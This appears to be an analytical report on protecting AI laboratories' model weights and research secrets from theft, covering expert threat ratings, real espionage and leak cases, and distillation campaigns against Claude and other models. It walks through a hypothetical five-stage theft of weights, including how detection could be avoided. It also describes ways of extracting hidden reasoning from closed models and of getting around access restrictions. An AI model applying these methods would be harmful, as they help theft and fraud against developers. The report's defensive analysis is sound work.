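An AI laboratory buys chips and network equipment, rents computing power, and keeps its messages and documents in other companies' software. An attacker can tamper with what a supplier delivers, or break into the supplier and steal the laboratory's data. A cloud provider may hold both weights and research secrets, while a company that runs the laboratory's chat or document service may hold many of its secrets but probably not its weights.

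The laboratory's programmers also build on open-source packages, free software that outsiders often maintain. If an attacker gets harmful code into a popular package, everyone who installs the new version may install that code too. In December 2022, attackers compromised an experimental version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. They replaced one of its components with a malicious package that extracted data from the systems where it ran.

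In the 2026 ratings, attacks through software suppliers scored highly for every class of attacker. Hardware attacks were rated much harder for OC1 and OC2, because tampering with a chip or server takes physical access to it or a relationship with its manufacturer. States have more options, such as intercepting equipment during delivery or setting up companies that pose as suppliers, research partners or conference organisers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention sham investment or takeover talks, in which a laboratory might explain its methods to impress the other side.

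In 2024, RAND rated amateurs' chance of success with outside code at less than 20%. The change since then could mean that such attacks have become easier, or that research secrets are easier to reach this way because they are stored on ordinary programmers' machines. It could also come from a different group of experts or rating method.

### How far to trust the ratings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. Participants judged attacks and defences on worksheets they received two weeks before the workshop. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked for comments on a draft of their framework.

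The workshop was small and its expertise uneven. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in supply chains and one in AI research. Their backgrounds seem to have influenced their opinions. Some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most intelligence experts thought it essential against states. A group with more cybersecurity specialists might have worried less about hidden microphones.

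In 2025, the experts answered yes or no on whether each route was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. If that score follows the share of experts who said yes, it measures agreement rather than the chance of success. All 20 could call an attack feasible even if each expected it to work only one time in three. The 2026 scores are therefore hard to compare with those from 2024, which represent ranges of probability. The study cites an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, so readers cannot check how far human intelligence was ahead of the other threats.

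The 2024 numbers have other weaknesses. RAND later showed its experts tentative scores and asked them to correct any they thought were wrong, which may have biased their answers toward those scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The researchers then settled on what they called a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking but differed widely on side channels and on whether attackers have access to large stocks of zero-days.

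Secrecy probably makes the ratings too low for the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. An expert who relied on published cases would therefore underestimate what states can do. Experts who know the secret cases cannot show their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exaggerate.

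The ratings also become outdated. RAND marked seven of its 38 routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific routes, and AI agents that can carry out parts of an attack have improved greatly since May 2025. The studies are good evidence that these routes exist and that a laboratory should check them, but weak evidence of how often any of them would succeed today.

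### A theft of weights, step by step

A hypothetical theft of weights might go through five stages, each of which gives the laboratory a chance to notice.

1. **Entry.** The attacker tricks an employee into giving up a login, or gets in through a supplier's software. The employee may report a suspicious message, or the security team may see a login from an unfamiliar device.
2. **Wider access.** The first account cannot reach the weights, so the attacker looks for one that can. Unusual requests for access may raise an alarm. The attacker may also open a honeypot, a decoy system that no honest employee has a reason to use.
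3. **Reaching the weights.** The attacker gets into a system that can read the weight file. A log should record this, and the laboratory may require a second person to approve it.
4. **Copying.** The attacker makes a copy that is easier to remove. A laboratory that keeps track of all copies of its weights could spot a new file of this size.
5. **Removal.** The copy leaves over the network, in hours or in months depending on the speed, or on a storage device. Unusual traffic or a search at the exit could still reveal it.

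Suppose the laboratory has an independent 30% chance of noticing the attacker at each of the five stages. The chance that it notices at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An employee who already has permission to work with the weights can start at the third stage, which lowers the chance to about 66%. Each extra copy that a research team keeps on a less protected machine may also let an attacker skip the stages that the laboratory watches most closely.

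Detecting a theft helps only if someone stops it before the copying finishes. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the whole file to an outside machine in a little over two hours. A slower connection would give the security team days or weeks to investigate an alert and stop the transfer. The attacker may also try to erase the logs, so the SL4 benchmark includes hardware protection for them.

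### A theft of a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary laboratory in which one team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the compute needed for training. A researcher on another team, who is deciding which data to collect next, asks a colleague how the recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher saves a copy on her laptop.

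Nobody has acted maliciously so far, but an attacker no longer needs to break into the training team's systems. Access to the laptop or to any channel member's login is enough. With a login, the attacker signs in as that employee, reads the message and leaves. The attacker doesn't need to copy a large file, and the traffic looks normal because employees read their messages all day. The laboratory's best chance of detecting the theft is to notice the login. In this scenario it keeps no record of who has read the recipe, so it may never learn what the attacker saw.

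The laboratory would have had more chances to detect the theft if the colleague had sent only a summary, through a channel that records transfers between teams. The researcher needed only an explanation of how the recipe's efficiency changed with the data. An attacker who took over her account would then have found only the summary and would have had to ask the other team for the rest. A series of unusual requests could have triggered an alert. The laboratory can also put a different hidden mark in each copy of a document. If a leaked copy later turns up elsewhere, the mark may show whose it was, though the rival will already have read it.

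None of these measures would record a conversation. The same researcher might spend a few minutes at a conference explaining to a friendly stranger, who seems to work on a similar problem, why her laboratory has changed its approach to data. The laboratory would find out only if she reported the conversation, and she would have no reason to if it had seemed like ordinary shop talk.

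## What thefts and leaks are on record?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a state stealing the weights of a leading AI model. Most known cases involve employees and research secrets, and the evidence for them varies widely. Only one has led to a criminal conviction.

| Case | Target | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Designs for AI chips and data centres | Convicted of theft, appealing; judge threw out the espionage convictions |
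| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Charged, free on bond |
| Xuechen Li, xAI, 2025 | Secrets about the Grok chatbot | Alleged in a civil suit |
| xAI against OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Source code and other secrets | Dismissed, xAI appealing |
| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | Reported in the press |
| Meta's Llama, 2023 | Weights | Undisputed leak, no known espionage |
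| A Mistral model, 2024 | Weights | Leak confirmed by the company |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and gave him access to confidential documents about them. *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the Department of Justice's press release on the first indictment, dates his first secret upload to May 21, 2022. About three weeks later, the head of a young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer. Ding kept uploading files until May 2, 2023. He spent five of those months in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company.

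According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software for preventing leaks of confidential data did not catch him. The new files presumably lacked the labels or patterns that the software was designed to detect, and uploads to a Google service may have looked ordinary.

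The first indictment listed more than 500 files. The count had risen to more than 1,000 by February 2025, when prosecutors announced new charges in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. At trial they described more than two thousand pages. They called 105 of the documents trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

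These secrets covered the systems Google uses to train and run its models: its own AI chip (the Tensor Processing Unit), its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of secrets in the charges was model weights. These designs would be most useful to an organisation that could build chips or connect thousands of them, and a new company would have needed a great deal of money to do either.

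Ding meant to raise that money. By May 2023 he was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still working for Google. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could build such a supercomputer. A company document mentioned his experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google found out because Ding had promoted the company in public. On November 24, 2023, he presented it at an investor conference in Beijing. Early the next month, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned of the Beijing presentation, according to Newser's *Feds*, a summary of the indictment. It reviewed its surveillance footage,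 cut off Ding's access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads.

By then, about 19 months had passed since Ding's first upload and almost eight since his last. The logs had recorded what he did, but apparently nobody had a reason to look at them. If he had kept quiet about his company, Google might not have discovered the theft.

### Theft without a proven link to the state

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on espionage charges related to AI.

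Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them, as the law requires. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files. The jury rejected the argument, but if the figure is right, Google had hardly restricted access to this material within the company. The lawyers also said that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Prosecutors replied that the files would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process". The conviction does not show how much the files would have helped a Chinese company, and there is no public evidence that anyone built anything with them.

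The espionage counts depended on whether Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the Chinese government did not need to have ordered the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors relied on Ding's presentations, which cited China's national AI policies, and on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. They also argued that he intended to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

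On August 20, Judge Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's economic espionage convictions, ruling that no rational jury could have found the necessary intent or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. He said there was no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it any secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He said the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Although the theft got past Google's security, the judge described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

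Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

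In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department acted under a law covering those who commit, support or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions are an administrative decision without the weight of a verdict, and the espionage convictions remain overturned.

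### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is at a much earlier stage. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors say someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

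Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use it. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), he used a workplace software tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars before the recorder appeared. On October 5 he allegedly returned and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder.

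The FBI arrested him on October 9. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but not with economic espionage or working for a foreign government. Officials went further in public statements. The FBI director spoke of an attempt to capture sensitive communications about OpenAI's technology, and the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats.

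Prosecutors raised a possible Saudi connection when they asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody. They cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), they also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave for Saudi Arabia in October. A judge ordered him held on October 19 as a flight risk. By November 25 he was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

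Contact with a royal and a paid flight are consistent with a state operation, but also with a well-connected family. The physical evidence is stronger, because OpenAI has the recorders. If the allegations are true, an employee used a hidden microphone in a room where people discuss secrets, one of the routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had added to RAND's list only that year. OpenAI found this microphone within about two days, but the public evidence does not show whether there were earlier ones.

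### xAI's suits

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of stealing trade secrets about its chatbot Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) also accuses him of breach of contract, fraud and unlawful access to computer data. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleges that Li sold about $7 million of its shares, resigned three days later and planned to take the secrets to OpenAI. The company says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and also admitted trying to conceal it.

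A signed admission by Li would be strong evidence, but the public account of it comes from the company suing him. The FBI was also investigating Li in February 2026. A lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) explained that anything Li said in the civil case could help the prosecution, while his silence could count against him there.

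xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff and encouraging them to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. xAI tried again in March with more detail about Li's recruitment.

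On June 15 Lin dismissed the new version too, this time without permission to amend it. She wrote that asking a candidate about past work is routine in hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If such questions counted as encouraging theft, any employer who asked them could be liable. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she also found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. xAI took the case to a federal appeals court in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

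The dismissal did not decide whether Li stole anything. Lin ruled that xAI had not alleged enough to hold OpenAI responsible, so the case ended before the court could examine OpenAI's code or research records. Even with those records, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes as one of the hardest questions in such cases. A rival can say that it found the same method independently.

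### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

The best-known break-in by an outsider became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

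According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the FBI or the public. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. How they reached that belief is not public. An intelligence service could also have bought the material from the hacker later.

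The intrusion was more like the hypothetical theft of a training recipe from a chat channel than a theft of weights. Nobody has published a list of what the messages contained, so outsiders cannot estimate what they were worth to a rival.

### Weights that escaped without spies

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them through a file-sharing network. Assuming two bytes per parameter, the four models totaled about 235 gigabytes, which takes about half an hour to transfer at one gigabit per second.

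The leaker probably did not have to break into anything, because Meta was already sending the files to people outside the company. Within days a programmer had published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those already downloaded. That July, Meta openly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when one of its models appeared on a public site under another name. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. A laboratory that gives its weights to customers or partners therefore depends on their security and on the honesty of their staff.

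Neither leak is good evidence of how hard it would be to steal a leading closed model today. Meta had chosen to distribute LLaMA, and Mistral had given its model to customers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on systems that they or their cloud providers control. The leaks do show how quickly the public learns of a theft when the thief wants to share the weights.

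### What the silence can show

American officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, but they have published no comparable account of a state copying a leading laboratory's model weights. This could mean that no state has succeeded, that the victim has not noticed, or that those who know have kept it secret.

A short calculation shows how much the silence should count. Let p be the probability, judged before looking at the public record, that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. Let n be the chance that someone notices such a theft, and d the chance that a noticed theft has become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft is:

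Probability of theft given silence = p × (1 − n × d) ÷ (1 − p × n × d)

Suppose the initial probability of a theft is 30%. If a victim has a 50% chance of noticing a theft and a 40% chance of disclosing one it notices, the absence of a public report lowers that probability only to about 26%. If both chances were 90%, it would fall to less than 8%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the absence of reports is reassuring only when victims are likely to detect thefts and disclose them.

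The known cases give reasons to doubt that laboratories notice every theft or disclose the ones they notice. Google missed Ding's copying for 19 months, until it learned that he had presented at an investor conference. A professional intelligence service would probably avoid that kind of exposure. OpenAI noticed the 2023 intrusion but kept it from the public for more than a year. A company that admits a theft may lose customers, invite lawsuits or show the thief how much it knows. Investigators may also want the theft kept quiet while they watch the thief. American rules require listed companies to disclose cyberattacks that they judge important to investors, but the government can delay disclosure for national security reasons, and many AI laboratories have been private companies.

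Governments can keep a known leak secret for decades. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb during the Second World War. American codebreakers identified him by 1950, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the government released the decoded messages.

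Court cases are also a poor sample of all thefts. A criminal case usually needs a suspect whom the police can arrest and a victim willing to cooperate. Police can arrest a careless engineer in California, but usually not a hacker working for a foreign government from its own territory. The number of insiders on the public record is therefore weak evidence about whether employees steal more than foreign hackers do.

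A lack of public reports is much stronger evidence against theft by some actors than by others. If a hobbyist had stolen and published the weights of a leading closed model, everyone would probably know within days, as with LLaMA. A state that ran a stolen model on its own machines might leave no public sign, and most of the top-priority state attacks known to RAND's experts left none.

### How much did earlier thefts help the thief?

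The Soviet atomic bomb is the classic example of espionage speeding up a technology. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which would mean espionage saved roughly two to three years.

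Even with a good description of the bomb, the Soviet Union needed four years to build one. It had little uranium at first and had to find more, build reactors and produce enough plutonium. Its scientists also had to check the intelligence, because it might have been wrong or planted. By 1951 they had tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which supports Holloway's view that they could have built a bomb without copying one.

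The comparison with Fuchs's atomic espionage fits research secrets fairly well, because a training recipe is of little use without chips, just as bomb instructions are of little use without uranium. It fits model weights less well. Fuchs handed over instructions for making a bomb, but a thief with a weight file has the finished product and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The thief can also test a stolen model in an afternoon by asking it questions.

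Unlike an atomic bomb, a stolen AI model that can do research can help develop its successor, so the thief's gain may grow after the theft. However, the Soviet Union had no free alternative to the American bomb, whereas an AI lab's rivals can download open-weight models that are about four months behind the best closed ones. A stolen model would therefore save a capable rival months at first, not years.

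In a more recent case, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to receiving a trade secret stolen from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and paid a $60 million fine. Employees had taken Micron's files with them when they moved to UMC, which was then developing memory technology with Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company. In 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from American chipmaking equipment, and its plans for mass production soon stalled. A judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it took part in the theft.

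No matter what it knew, Jinhua could not make chips in large numbers without specialised machines, which only a few companies make and which it could not easily replace. Export controls could limit a thief of AI research secrets in the same way, by making it harder to buy enough chips for training. But someone who steals a finished model needs far fewer chips and may already own them or be able to rent them.

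## Does copying a model through its answers make theft unnecessary?

Anyone who can open an account can buy a closed model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it is the subject of most American accusations against Chinese AI companies. It requires no spies or break-ins, so a rival that only wants to keep up with released products may have little need for theft. But distillation works only on models the rival can query, and outsiders cannot normally query a laboratory's internal models.

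### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 to train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". They had image and speech recognition in mind, but the idea also works for language models, which assign a probability to every word that could come next. The student learns to match these probabilities by making the following quantity as small as possible:

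Loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "river" 60%, "lake" 30% and "sea" 10%, the student learns from all three numbers. A customer who uses the teacher over the internet normally sees only the word it picks. If that word is "river", the customer can only train the student to make "river" more likely:

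Loss = −log q(river)

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's distillation is better described as synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. A thief with the weights could see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, so a stolen model would also be a better teacher than one available only through its answers.

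A company that wants to distil a rival's model first chooses prompts that exercise the ability it wants to copy, such as finding bugs in a large program. A typical dataset has about a million prompts, and Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that good prompts are often the hardest thing to get. The company sends the prompts to the rival's model and records the answers. It also tries to obtain the model's reasoning, because a model learns much more from worked steps than from final answers alone. Then it filters the results, for example by running any code to see whether it works. Finally, it trains its own model to predict the text that passes, word by word.

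The teacher model can also clean a company's existing data or grade the student model's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of grading the translation of a whole codebase into another programming language. Only a very capable model can judge whether every connected feature still works, so its grades are valuable to a company whose own models cannot do this reliably.

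Copying a model through its answers isn't certain to work. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. A smaller model is also often a better teacher than the most capable one.

### What the student does not get

Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told American senators in April 2026 that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but can help a company speed up or skip some stages of training (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The company still has to build a capable model of its own.

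| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The finished model | Training data for its own model |
| Abilities | All of them, including any the rival has not noticed | Those that its prompts draw out, often in a weaker form |
| Architecture | Largely visible in the file | Hidden |
| Training methods | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden |
| Work before use | Getting the model to run | Training a model, then filtering answers and training it further |
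| Models within reach | Any whose file the thief can copy | Only those the rival can question |

A company that asks a model only about software will copy little of what the model knows about biological viruses. The company may also miss abilities that appear only in long tasks with many tools, because it has to set up those tasks before it can record how the model handles them.

Anthropic argues that models distilled from its own are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Stealing the weights carries a similar risk, because a thief can train a stolen model to drop its safeguards.

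### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column of the table multiplies each company's number of exchanges by Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

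| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on politically sensitive topics | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 130–325 billion |

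DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies but made less than 1% of the requests. Lambert expected its requests to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspected a small team was responsible. He thought the MiniMax and Moonshot totals could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens.

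CNAS's comparison exaggerates how much DeepSeek obtained. It divides the total equally among the three companies and says that each share exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the estimated 6.4 billion tokens used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times that number, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the R1 dataset.

Distillation on this scale is cheap, and a company caught doing it loses some accounts. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, less than the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

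Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced others to particular DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

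Anthropic's post describes this evidence but does not include the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The company also competes with the firms it accused, and it uses the findings to argue for American chip export controls, which it already supported. But OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google also described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name the company behind it.

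### The advisory of September 2026

In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote in an advisory that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They alleged, for example, that Alibaba had used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction.

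Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies needed intermediaries. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", services that resell access to American models and hide where requests come from. According to CNAS, the most popular reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. One operator lists banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. These services also carry requests for help with translation or coding, which makes distillation harder to spot. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

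The companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, according to the agencies. Their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them.

Part of the advisory's chronology cannot be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But their list includes xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025; OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released that August; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. At most three of the twelve were available before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after V3. The list also includes "GPT-4 Nano", probably a mistake for GPT-4.1 nano.

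The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 in the second half of 2025. In that case the end date is wrong, but the rest of the accusation could still be true. The error still makes the list weaker evidence of what went into the models that made DeepSeek famous. The list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI allows others to build on.

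The agencies also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those features show that the companies wanted the data, but they don't show how much the data improved the companies' models.

### How the laboratories can respond

The advisory recommends that laboratories look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. It also recommends that they share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, since a distiller can split its requests among many services. Finally, it recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data.

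Altering answers is risky if the laboratory suspects the wrong people. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detection system catches 90% of distillers but also flags 1% of honest customers. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. For each distiller who got worse answers, about 11 honest customers would also get them without being told. A laboratory can make fewer of these mistakes by requiring several signs of distillation before it acts, but it would then miss more distillers.

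Companies face legal obstacles to sharing information. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises its customers not to pass their requests to the companies that make the models. American firms are also unsure how far antitrust and privacy law allows them to exchange warnings, and CNAS wants the government to clarify this.

### Hidden reasoning

Leading developers often hide a model's reasoning from customers, partly to make distillation harder. Distillers have tried to get around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The result might not match how Claude had actually reached the answer, but it could still be useful for training.

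Researchers have since found more direct methods. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper in which eight researchers showed how to obtain hidden reasoning from closed models. The researchers suggested that Moonshot AI might have used such a method for its Kimi models, and also raised suspicions about Z.AI's GLM-5.2. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens the record of a long session so the model can keep working. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

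The Xint finding shows that outsiders could reuse reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden. It is not evidence that a Chinese company did so, despite the article's headline. Developers can also fix such flaws once they know about them.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also train models on the outputs of commercial ones, and Toner says most people accept this as long as the researchers are not building a competing product. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI object to the Chinese campaigns because they believe the Chinese companies are building competing products, in breach of the terms of service.

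Lambert doubts that the practice is unusual. He says that any training on synthetic data from someone else's model is arguably distillation, and that developers have taken no action against smaller model builders who do it. China's commerce ministry made a similar point about American companies when it rejected the September accusations. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a Western laboratory that legally learned from Moonshot's Kimi, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models. However, the Chinese developers chose to publish their weights, while the American companies set conditions on access.

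The way the companies obtained access may be more serious than what they did with the answers. According to CNAS, using false credentials may amount to wire fraud and unauthorised computer access under American law. Toner adds that if distillation recreates a competitor's training data, a court might treat it as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court against the accused companies.

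On the public evidence, the Chinese campaigns look more like large-scale breach of contract, probably with some fraud, than espionage. The companies obtained answers that the developers were already selling, and there is no sign that they entered the developers' internal systems.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied in July that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.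 He said Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which he joked would be a Guinness world record.

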